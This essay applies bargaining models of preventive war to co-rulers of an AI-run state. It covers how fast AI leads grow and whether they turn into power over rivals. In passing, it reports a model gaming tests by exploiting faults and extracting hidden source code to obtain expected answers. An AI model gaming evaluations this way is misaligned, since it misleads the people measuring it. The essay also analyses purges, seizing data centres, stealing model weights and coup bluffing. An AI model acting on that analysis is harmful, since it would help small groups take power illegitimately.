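Rulers do not always have less to fight about when AI is making the state rich. Suppose the rulers are less patient, with δ = 0.90, and face the same jump from 0.5 to 0.8. All the benefits to come are worth 10. Fighting gives the declining ruler 4, and the best credible offer is 4.24, so the rulers can settle.

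If total benefits grow by 5% a period, all benefits from today onwards are worth about 18.18. Fighting gives the declining ruler about 7.27, but the best credible offer is about 7.19. So the declining ruler attacks, although both rulers would have been much richer in peace.

Growth has this effect because it makes later benefits worth more, while today's are still worth 1. Today's benefits, the payment that needs no trust, are therefore a smaller share of the total. In the formulas, growth of 5% has the same effect as raising δ from 0.90 to 0.945, so rulers in a boom bargain as if they were more patient.

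The calculation assumes that growth continues whoever wins. If a fight would stop growth altogether, the best credible offer in this example would be worth about 12.1 and fighting only 4. Rulers therefore have more reason to fight if they could seize the data centres intact and inherit a working AI economy than if they would have to bomb the data centres and rebuild.

### The advantage of striking first

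Two rulers can have a commitment problem even if neither is growing stronger. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than face a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate by punishing whoever cheats, but this doesn't work for the gunslingers because the one who is shot can't retaliate.

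Suppose the first ruler wins with probability p + f when striking first and p − f when struck first. To prefer peace, each ruler needs a share at least as large as they could expect from attacking first. That is (p + f)(1 − d) for one and (1 − p + f)(1 − d) for the other. Together these come to more than the whole when

2f(1 − d) > d.

If a fight destroys a fifth of the benefits, patient rulers can't settle once f, the amount that striking first adds to a ruler's chance of winning, exceeds 0.125. At that threshold, if the rulers are evenly matched, each has a 62.5% chance of winning by striking first and a 37.5% chance if the other strikes first. With a discount factor of δ = 0.95, the threshold rises slightly, to about 0.14.

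Powell shows that a first-strike advantage works by the same mechanism as before. A ruler who talks rather than strikes gives the other the chance to strike first, so waiting itself shifts power to the other ruler.

Access rights could produce this situation. Two co-rulers might both have administrator rights over the AI that runs the police and the drones, so that either could delete the other's credentials within minutes. Whoever did so first would control the security forces. Such a move might do very little damage. If d were only 5%, an f of just 0.026 would be enough, giving the ruler who acts first about a 52.6% chance of winning and the other 47.4%.

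This applies only if acting first improves the odds of winning. If the locked-out ruler could restore access within an hour by sending an engineer to the data centre, f would be small and the danger slight. Fearon distinguishes this first-strike advantage from two other meanings of "offensive advantage". If attacking merely takes fewer resources than defending, the range of acceptable deals shrinks, but no commitment problem arises. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat more likely, rulers who care most about survival may become more cautious.

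Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. Europe's leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the value of attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that July. Fearon thinks it more plausible that such advantages narrow the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes other causes of war more dangerous. Co-rulers who had shared administrator rights for years without incident would have similar reason to feel safe, until a new generation of AI made those rights much more valuable.

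Powell describes the expense of staying on guard as a separate reason to fight. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. Suppose two co-rulers each spend 12% of the state's benefits on guards, spare data centres and AI systems that watch the other. Only 76% is left to share. A fight that destroys 20% but ends the need for this spending would leave 80%. No division of the 76% gives both rulers as much as they can expect from fighting, even though the balance of power between them isn't shifting.

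### What the result assumes

The derivation uses two rulers who know the odds, a fight that settles the matter permanently, and no outsider who can enforce a promise.

The rising ruler could credibly promise a fixed share forever if a court or army that answered to neither ruler would reliably enforce the promise. Co-rulers who hold supreme power have no such authority above them unless they create one.

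It is less certain that a fight would settle anything. In the formal model, the loser never returns, but a purged co-ruler might keep a copy of the AI's weights or have supporters who could rebuild the programme elsewhere. Fighting would then secure less than M₂(t), so the declining ruler would have less reason to start. If a short fight were followed by a new race, the winner would also be exposed to the next rising ruler.

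The shift in power need not be certain, but both rulers have to assign it the same probability. Powell's 2004 version accounts for chance by using the average of what the rising ruler might be able to secure. Suppose that a training run next period will either raise the rising ruler's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.95 or change nothing, and that it can't be repeated. With δ = 0.95 and d = 0.2, no deal prevents a fight if both rulers put the run's probability of success above about 64%, but they can settle if both put it lower. If they disagree about the probability, the commitment problem combines with the problem of private information, which Fearon treats separately.

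The model treats each side as a single decision-maker, which is more accurate for a co-ruler, who is one person, than for a state. Powell also finds the same mechanism in models of conflict inside countries. In one, by Acemoglu and Robinson, a rich elite that has lost power launches a coup during an economic crisis. The poor majority would promise low taxes to prevent the coup, but the elite knows that the majority will raise taxes again when the crisis ends and the elite can no longer threaten a coup. In another, by Fearon, rebels fight while the government is temporarily weak because they expect it to take back any concessions once it is stronger.

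Powell thinks the strongest direct evidence for this mechanism comes from legislatures, where a party that unexpectedly wins control may lock in its policies by clumsy means because it expects to lose the next election. For wars between states, he suspects that differences in economic growth change military power too slowly to meet his condition. Fearon likewise thinks that fear of Russia's growth made Germany more willing to risk war in 1914 but did not cause the war by itself.

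Krainin's result weakens the objection that most shifts in power are too slow to cause a fight, though a slow shift must still be large to cause one. If AI shifts power as quickly as some people expect, it might meet the condition more easily than economic growth has. For this reason, the forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states. Powell proves that the condition never holds when power is stable, however much the rulers dislike or distrust each other.

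### Three or more rulers

Powell (2004) notes that the condition extends easily to more than two players. Each ruler then counts only on what they could secure even if all the others united against them. That is usually less than they could secure against a single opponent, so the surplus is larger and the condition is harder to meet. A deal could therefore be possible among five rulers where it would not be between two. In *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems*, Krainin and Wiseman (2016) model war among any number of countries whose strength changes partly by chance.

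The others could also ally against the rising ruler, but this can make an early attack more attractive. Suppose that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the combined strength, and that the rising ruler's strength is about to go from 1 to 4. Against a single opponent of strength 1, its chance rises from 0.5 to 0.8, as before, and the best credible offer falls short by 0.16. Against two allied opponents of strength 1 each, its chance rises from one third to two thirds. The allies can expect about 10.67 by fighting now, but the most they can credibly be offered is about 9.87, a shortfall of 0.80. The alliance makes the rising ruler relatively weaker after the shift, but it also gives the allies a much better chance of winning today, which they would lose by waiting. With these numbers, the rising ruler could not credibly offer the allies enough to prevent an attack unless there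 were at least six of them.

The members of such an alliance must also trust each other after they win. In *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006) study how ruling groups form when nobody can enforce a promise. They conclude that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones, and that the most powerful individuals may be left out of the ruling group.

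Suppose four rulers have strengths of 10, 5, 4 and 3, and any group with more than half of the total strength can remove the rest. The three weaker rulers have 12 out of 22, so together they can remove the strongest. After that, any two of them could remove the third, but the weaker of the two would refuse, because they would be left alone with a stronger ruler who could then remove them. If the strongest ruler's AI programme is about to raise their strength from 10 to 13, the three have to act before it does, because 13 is more than their combined 12.

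The prospects are worse for three rulers with strengths of 5, 4 and 3 if the strongest is about to reach 8. The two weaker rulers could remove the strongest today by acting together. But the ruler with 3 knows that the ruler with 4 could then remove them too. The ruler with 4 can promise not to, but nobody could enforce that promise afterwards either. The ruler with 3 may do just as well by siding with the rising ruler or doing nothing, and the shift would then go ahead even though the two weaker rulers could have stopped it.

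The rulers might also fight somebody else. Powell models a state with two factions, in which the faction in power goes to war with a foreign country it could have settled with, because winning would improve its chance of keeping power at home. War becomes more attractive to that faction as victory becomes more likely, the losses from fighting shrink, or control of the state becomes more valuable. A declining co-ruler who still commanded the armed forces might see a foreign war as a safer way to recover influence than attacking a colleague's data centres.

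## How fast could one ruler pull ahead?

A declining ruler deciding whether to attack needs to know how much time is left, which depends on how the rising ruler gains ground. Reassignment, which means taking existing chips or access, can happen in minutes. Compounding, in which a better model speeds up work on the next one, has so far taken months. Copying helps whoever is behind, since a ruler who obtains a colleague's model weights may need only an afternoon to close a gap that took a year to open.

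### Taking chips that already exist

Suppose two rulers each use half of the state's chips, but one also holds the administrator's credentials. If that ruler takes most of the colleague's chips for their own projects overnight, the split becomes 90–10, and they command nine times as much AI labour as the colleague without any research advance. Gaining the same lead through research would take almost 13 months if one ruler's AI labour doubled every four months while the other's stood still.

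AI use can become very unequal even where nobody is plotting. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at the prices outside customers pay. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. OpenAI's growth figures imply that the ratio between them rose from about 7.6 to 9.6 in one month.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their AI coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its staff. These are opinions about hypothetical trades, but they suggest that a ruler could seriously harm a co-ruler just by withdrawing access to AI.

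Frontier compute is likely to sit in a few very large sites, which makes it easier to seize. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and that data centres could cost hundreds of billions. Few organisations can pay that much. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on one demanding science test. A group that took over the industry would control only a handful of sites, so a member who seized one could greatly change the balance of power within the group.

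Reassignment gives the ruler only what it takes from a colleague, who may notice in time to reverse it. The ruler therefore has to use the advantage quickly, for example by changing who commands the guards. In Powell's terms, the shift is over before the rising ruler could compensate the colleague.

### What a few months' lead is worth

Compounding is slower because it requires building a better model. The best-known measure of how quickly models improve comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates tasks by how long they take a human expert, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do rather than how long the model takes, since AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

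The time horizon of AI models has grown very quickly. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), GPT-4 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2023, GPT-5 about three hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026. In January 2026, METR's fit to models released since 2024 gave a doubling time of 89 days. Later estimates are closer to four months, which is also the figure in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

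The table shows how many times longer the leader's tasks would be than the follower's if both improved at the same rate. The last column is hypothetical.

| Lead | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every four months | Doubling every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.06 | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| One month | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Four months | 2.6 | 2 | 4 |
| One year | 17 | 8 | 64 |

At the measured rates, a ruler who is a week ahead in research has an advantage of about 5%. Research alone could therefore open a decisive gap within days only if progress became many times faster than it is now.

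Four months is a realistic lead over a ruler who has no frontier model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that models anyone can download are about four months behind the best ones. If both rulers keep improving at the same rate, the ratio between their models' horizons stays at 2 to 2.6. The ratio grows only if one ruler improves faster. If two rulers started level, and one's horizon doubled every two months while the other's doubled every four, the first ruler's horizon would be eight times as long after a year.

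A model that can handle tasks twice as long does not double its owner's chance of winning a fight. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives a more practical idea of how much difference four months of model progress can make. METR randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 from February or Fable 5 from June, and gave them eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task, on which progress is easy to measure.

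### How far the measurements can be trusted

METR's estimates have become less reliable as models have improved. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it solves. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR calls any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. Lee points out that the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could have been noise.

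Models that cheat on tests make the problem worse. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited faults in the tests, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Depending on how METR treats such cases, the model's time horizon is either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours. The two estimates differ by a factor of over 20, about ten times the factor gained from a four-month lead. A co-ruler who used these tests to compare two frontier models could easily be wrong about which was ahead.

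The tests also favour work whose success a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version, published by METR in November 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful.

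Results from ordinary work are even more modest. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded on their own in 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and in 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Their 50% horizon in real research was therefore probably no more than a few hours, although by then METR's tests had put the best models' horizon above 16 hours.

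In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such figures that popular forecasts exaggerate what AI can do by a wide and growing margin. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Naam is probably right about the level, but the trend in OpenAI's data is steep too. In March, its agents succeeded in only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October, they did better than that on tasks twice as long, so the length of task they could handle at a 23% success rate had more than doubled in seven months.

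### Is progress itself getting faster?

If AI has begun to speed up AI research, a lead of the same number of months will soon give a ruler a larger advantage. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, studying whether this was happening there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The staff would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

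Much of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4.

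METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR roughly guesses AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting people rather than by working alone. METR may have overestimated the acceleration, because the index covers easily checked tasks and because Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't resolve these uncertainties, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

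Anthropic's own claims had been more cautious. In August the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). It was less confident in that judgement than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research, up from under 1% in February, although its own models made the ratings.

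These figures seem to conflict partly because they use different baselines. METR compares Anthropic's progress now with its past progress, whereas Anthropic compared its research with what it could do without AI. If AI caused 80% of a twofold acceleration, Anthropic would still progress at about 1.2 times its old pace without that extra help, so the help would make it about 1.7 times as fast, which is short of double. AI could also lead a quarter of the work without doubling the overall pace if people still did the slowest parts.

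Staff report larger speedups, but their reports are much less reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR regards these estimates as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had earlier criticised the company for relying on a small survey in its February risk report.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter way to interpret claims that AI has made staff more productive. A fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy without AI if its technical staff could each do four hours' work in every hour. Redwood thinks it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

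An outsider would have missed part of the acceleration. METR's figure was higher than Anthropic's earlier published estimate of 1.7 because it included models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The thezvi blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. A co-ruler who judged a colleague by the models in general use might likewise not know about the newest ones.

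### When research feeds on itself

Forethought expects that the first project whose AI can do AI research by itself might quickly leave its competitors far behind. Researchers call such rapid progress a software intelligence explosion if it comes from better algorithms and training methods rather than more chips. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that some economic models predict automated research would compress many years of progress into months.

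Whether the process speeds up or fades depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Suppose that each time the total research effort to date doubles, the quality of AI software doubles r times. Suppose also that AI does all the research, so that software twice as good supplies twice as much effort. Each doubling of quality then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first takes four months, the next three take:

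- about 2.8, 2 and 1.4 months if r = 2
- four months each if r = 1
- 8, 16 and 32 months if r = 0.5

With r = 2, the formula implies infinitely good software in less than 14 months, so it must fail at some point. Before then, a constant lead in time becomes much more valuable. A ruler who started four months before a colleague would have software twice as good as the colleague's when the colleague began. Eight months later, it would be nearly 12 times as good, even though both followed the same path. Forethought warns more generally that a delay of months could come to mean an enormous gap.

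Nobody knows r precisely, and it may change as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough to run away this way. METR's later findings at Anthropic do not overturn that conclusion, because a pace that has doubled once may not keep rising. But METR saw a significant risk of further acceleration, which makes the conclusion less reassuring.

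AI agents working alone were still poor researchers in mid-2026. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six AI models tried to shorten the training time of a small language model, which volunteers had already made many times faster to train. Each model could spend up to $10,000 on computing and running costs. The best two made improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimates, very roughly, that people spend $2,500 for each 1% improvement, so they would have achieved about 4% with the same budget.

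OpenAI's agents are similarly uneven, succeeding in 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involve launching one. A ruler who replaced all the human researchers with agents to work in secret might therefore have fallen behind. As of December 2026, METR's cost test had not covered any of the newest models, so this obstacle may already be smaller.

### Why experiments favour whoever holds the chips

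The formula above assumes that research needs only AI labour, but researchers also have to test their ideas, usually by training models and comparing them. In METR's cost study, the volunteers said they had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. A thousand AI researchers can propose more ideas than ten can, but if they share the same chips, most of those ideas will have to wait to be tested.

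This shortage could stop an intelligence explosion. If r is still 2, but doubling the quality of software raises research effort by only a third because there are no more chips for experiments, each doubling takes about 6% longer than the last. In the earlier case, each took about 30% less time.

A similar limit might explain part of the gap between what Anthropic's staff report and what METR measured. Suppose AI makes people 12 times as fast at work that takes up 55% of research time, while the other 45%, which includes waiting for training runs, takes as long as before. The whole process then becomes only about twice as fast.

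Reassigning chips can therefore also speed up compounding. Suppose two rulers have the same model and equally good AI researchers, but one has 90% of the chips and the other has 10%, so the first can run nine times as many experiments. The first ruler will progress less than nine times as fast, because many experiments test similar ideas. If the rate of progress rises with the square root of the number of experiments, the first ruler's models will improve three times as fast. If they double in quality every four months and the other ruler's double every twelve, they would be four times as good as the other ruler's after a year.

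METR found no evidence that a shortage of compute for experiments would halt progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. METR has little confidence in this finding, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Anthropic also has a great many chips, and a co-ruler left with a tenth of the state's compute would run short much sooner.

### How copying closes a gap

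A thief could copy the 2.5 terabytes of model weights described in *AI 2027* in about 33 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the thief already had suitable chips and the software to run the model, the theft could erase a year's lead in model quality the same day.

If only the original owner keeps training after a theft, the gap starts to reopen at once, and the stolen copy loses its value sooner when progress is faster. Suppose models double in quality every four months, and a follower steals the latest one every four months but does no research. The follower is level on the day of each theft and a factor of two behind just before the next. If the doubling time fell to one month, the follower would be a factor of 16 behind just before each theft.

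Stealing a copy of a model also doesn't provide the chips to run it. Forethought similarly argues that sharing models openly may not prevent a dangerous concentration of power if a few people hold most of the compute needed to get the best results.

Rulers who fall behind can copy the leader's methods as well as its model weights. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish saying that the company withheld the causes of its speed-up partly to avoid giving others "a roadmap" for going faster. A rising ruler would have the same reason for secrecy. But if a discovery is simple enough to describe in a conversation, one researcher who changes sides could give it away.

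Leads between the large AI companies often look short. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days that month. But release dates don't show what each company was holding back, and a company may time a release to answer a rival's. Each of the three has large amounts of compute and its own research staff, and a co-ruler who had lost both to a colleague could not expect to catch up as quickly.

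## Would a lead in AI become power over the other rulers?

A co-ruler who is a year behind in AI and lacks the chips to catch up would not necessarily lose a fight. Powell's condition depends on the rising ruler's chance of winning, which may have little to do with how well a model scores on tests. A model that can handle research tasks twice as long might raise that chance by 30 percentage points or not at all, depending on what it can do to the other rulers' guards, communications and weapons.

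### What a better model could do in a fight

The best current evidence comes from testing how well models can break into computer systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges and has models attack them. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version soon succeeded in 6 of 10. But these networks were small and undefended, and AISI had already given the models a way in.

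A harder range called Zero Energy has stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took control in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The newer Astra model's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

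A model's general abilities can improve steadily while its chance of breaking into a particular network rises from almost zero to near certainty. If that network carries orders to drones, a lead of one model generation could matter a great deal.

The test favoured the attackers. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the models from hacking, and an error in the network's setup let the models reach internal systems more easily than intended. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI was responding to the attack. The result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team, as an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

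Some of these reservations matter less among co-rulers. A ruler who controls training can remove a model's safeguards, and one who shares a government network with colleagues already has access to it. The absence of defenders still matters, because in fifteen hours a colleague's staff could notice an intrusion and disconnect the machines, if they are watching and have AI good enough to help them.

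Advocates of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, expect it to bring much more than better hacking. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the defence analyst Karl Mueller lists four advantages they have claimed for a state that has it:

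- military and cyber attacks that other states could not defend against
- defences that would make it invulnerable, even to a large nuclear strike
- explosive economic growth
- control of information strong enough to manipulate an adversary's political system.

A co-ruler would need only modest versions of these abilities. Surveillance of a ruling group means following a few colleagues and their aides around one capital, rather than thousands of soldiers and weapons in a rival country. An AI system with access to cameras, phone records and travel bookings might work out where each colleague will be on a given night and which guards will be on duty. It could then compare thousands of plans for arresting them. Persuasion could also matter if it won over the few officers who command the palace guard, even if public opinion didn't change.

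Automated forces would change the odds most directly, but they may take longest to arrive. The military analyst Paul Scharre told 80,000 Hours that a shift to warfare by large swarms of autonomous drones will probably come over the next several decades. But Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, warned a US Senate committee that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon", The Washington Times (2025) reported.

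### Why a lead may not be enough against a nuclear state

James Fearon, whose 1995 article explained why a shift in power can cause war, doubts that such a weapon would let one great power conquer another. He gives his reasons in an essay in the same 2025 volume, which RAND published with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

Fearon's argument starts from the fact that nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome may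 outbid the stronger one.

AI could undo this only if it made it possible to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once, or to stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation in advance. Even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success, because it would have no comparable events to learn from.

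He draws on Edward Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, which makes a stronger claim. Geist argues that it may be impossible for any computer to combine the data from all the sensors needed for such a strike, and that the defender can always make the problem harder by adding decoys. Other cheap defenses include disconnecting command systems from outside networks, sending orders using codes printed on paper, and tossing a coin to choose between plans. No AI could predict the toss without information it has no way of getting.

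Perfect missile defence faces similar obstacles. Fearon notes that even if it became possible, a threatened country could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's territory and hide them there.

Fearon also expects that there will almost always be a delay between a new weapon concept and its use. If an AI designs a superb drone swarm, somebody still has to build the factories and production lines, and the armed forces have to make thousands of decisions about how to use it. The people involved want different things and have information they don't share, and more intelligence does not remove these conflicts.

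Fearon concedes that AI would affect conventional war. If only one state could find every intrusion into its own systems while disabling the enemy's communications, it might gain a large advantage for a while. If both sides had similar abilities, each would worry that the other had secretly got into its systems, which might make both more reluctant to start anything complicated. If AI could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, Fearon is not sure what anyone could do about it.

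### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the point about delay to the whole economy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate advances in AI methods from the products built on them and from the adoption of those products. The later stages can go only as fast as organisations change. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually for similar reasons, especially where mistakes could be dangerous.

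Clark (2025) writes in *Import AI 430* that a preventive attack becomes more likely if AI improves itself and quickly changes the military balance. If AI instead spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind may feel it has time to catch up.

This objection is strong against the idea that one of today's governments could gain decisive power from a few months' lead, but weaker when applied to a ruling group that already depends on AI. Such a group would have spent years building the drones, connecting the police databases and replacing the guards. A new model could then be installed across the existing force as a software update.

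Slow adoption therefore mainly affects when co-rulers would reach that position. It would still protect them against a new kind of weapon that needs new factories, because if one ruler started building the factories, the others would probably see it. A lead in AI also brings less power for as long as people still guard the capital.

### How co-rulers differ from states

Fearon's point about complex operations applies only partly to co-rulers. An operation with ten independent steps, each with a 99% chance of working, succeeds about 90% of the time. With a thousand such steps, it almost never succeeds. Disarming a nuclear power looks like a thousand-step operation, while arresting four colleagues who attend the same weekly meeting looks more like a ten-step one.

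Nobody can rehearse a purge on the real guards without revealing the plan, but a ruler who administers the AI could test parts of it, for example by cutting off a colleague's access for a minute and calling it a fault. The rulers also know one another's habits and staff far better than hostile governments do.

A bigger difference is that co-rulers are less able to retaliate against each other than rival states are. The United States and China can threaten each other's cities because each has weapons the other cannot reach. Co-rulers live in the same city and rely on the same power grid, so one who commands the nuclear forces can hardly use them on a colleague, and might have lost command of them by the time that colleague attempts an arrest.

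A threatened ruler could prepare other ways to retaliate, such as explosives in the data centres or a trusted aide abroad who would give the model weights to a foreign government. Fearon's greatest worry about AGI is that it would help individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons. Such weapons might also let a purged ruler's followers take revenge.

In the model, retaliation preserves peace by raising d, the share of benefits that a fight destroys. Suppose a fight between two patient, evenly matched rulers would destroy only 5% of the benefits. If one ruler's chance of winning were about to jump from 0.5 to 0.8, no deal would be possible. Now suppose each ruler also has a hidden weapon with a one-in-three chance of destroying everything if its owner loses. The winner can then expect to keep only 63% of the benefits (95% × 2/3). The declining ruler could expect 0.5 × 63%,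 or about 32% of the total, by fighting now, and the rising ruler could expect 0.8 × 63%, or about 51%, by fighting after the shift. These shares add up to about 82%, which is less than the total, so a deal is possible.

The result depends on the weapon staying hidden. If the new model can also find and disable the declining ruler's weapon, the rising ruler can expect 0.8 × 95%, or 76%, after the shift. The two claims then add up to about 108%, so no division satisfies both, and the declining ruler has to act while the weapon still works. Rulers who deliberately kept one another vulnerable would have to make sure that better AI couldn't remove that vulnerability for only one side.

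Sharing a capital also makes an early attack easier. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, disputes that the United States and China could restrain each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. It argues that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify a war. A co-ruler might have to reach only two or three data centres in the same country, and might already have engineers working inside them.

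### What a ruler without AI could still use

An ordinary pass to the data centre might be the most useful asset. Someone who can enter with a few loyal engineers can shut down machines that would take months to hack from outside. A ruler who commands human troops could then hold the site. A ruler who controls the electricity supply could cut the power from a distance, but data centres usually have batteries and generators, so the machines might keep running until the fuel ran out.

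Cutting the network cables may be enough to stop a ruler from using a lead in AI against the others. An AI that controls drones through a network loses control of them when the link fails, unless the drones carry their own models. Such an attack would leave the chips intact for the winner to reconnect, which makes a fight harder to prevent.

Some of the defences Fearon describes for states would suit a ruler with no AI. Guards could carry radios that connect to nothing else and take orders from printed code tables. Their commander could draw lots each morning to decide where the ruler sleeps. These precautions are slow and tiresome, but they would make a plan based on yesterday's surveillance less reliable.

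A ruler whose colleague had cut off access to the best model could also use a public one. In AISI's tests on The Last Ones, GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out less than seven months earlier. Such a model could help look for intruders and draft plans if the ruler still had chips to run it on. But it might be little use against an opponent whose newest model had just become able to defeat the network's defences.

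Most of these assets depend on people, so they lose value as AI replaces those people. Suppose a ruler who commands the human guards would have a 70% chance of winning a fight today. Next year machines that obey a colleague will replace the guards, and the chance will fall to 20%. This drop of 50 percentage points is twice the shift needed to rule out a deal between patient rulers if a fight destroys a fifth of the benefits. The ruler's present strength is a good reason to attack before the guards are replaced, so it does not make the group safer.

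A ruler could instead refuse to let the guards be automated. That would preserve the current balance of power for as long as the refusal held.

### Winning because others expect it

The chance of winning may also depend on what people believe it to be. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that most officers in a military coup want to be on the winning side and to avoid a battle within their own army, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Plotters succeed by making their victory look inevitable, which is one reason they rush to seize broadcasting stations. A small force can therefore defeat a much larger one that never fights.

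Suppose ten commanders guard the capital, and a ruler announces that a new model has taken control of the drone network. Three commanders believe it and change sides. Three more follow because the first three did, and the last four then join the majority. The ruler has won over all ten, even though only three believed the claim, which may have been false.

An advantage in AI suits this kind of bluff because rivals can't easily check it. They can count tanks, but even professional testers disagree by a large factor about how capable some frontier models are. A ruler who can forge a colleague's voice or control the phone network for an hour could also make it look as if other units had already surrendered.

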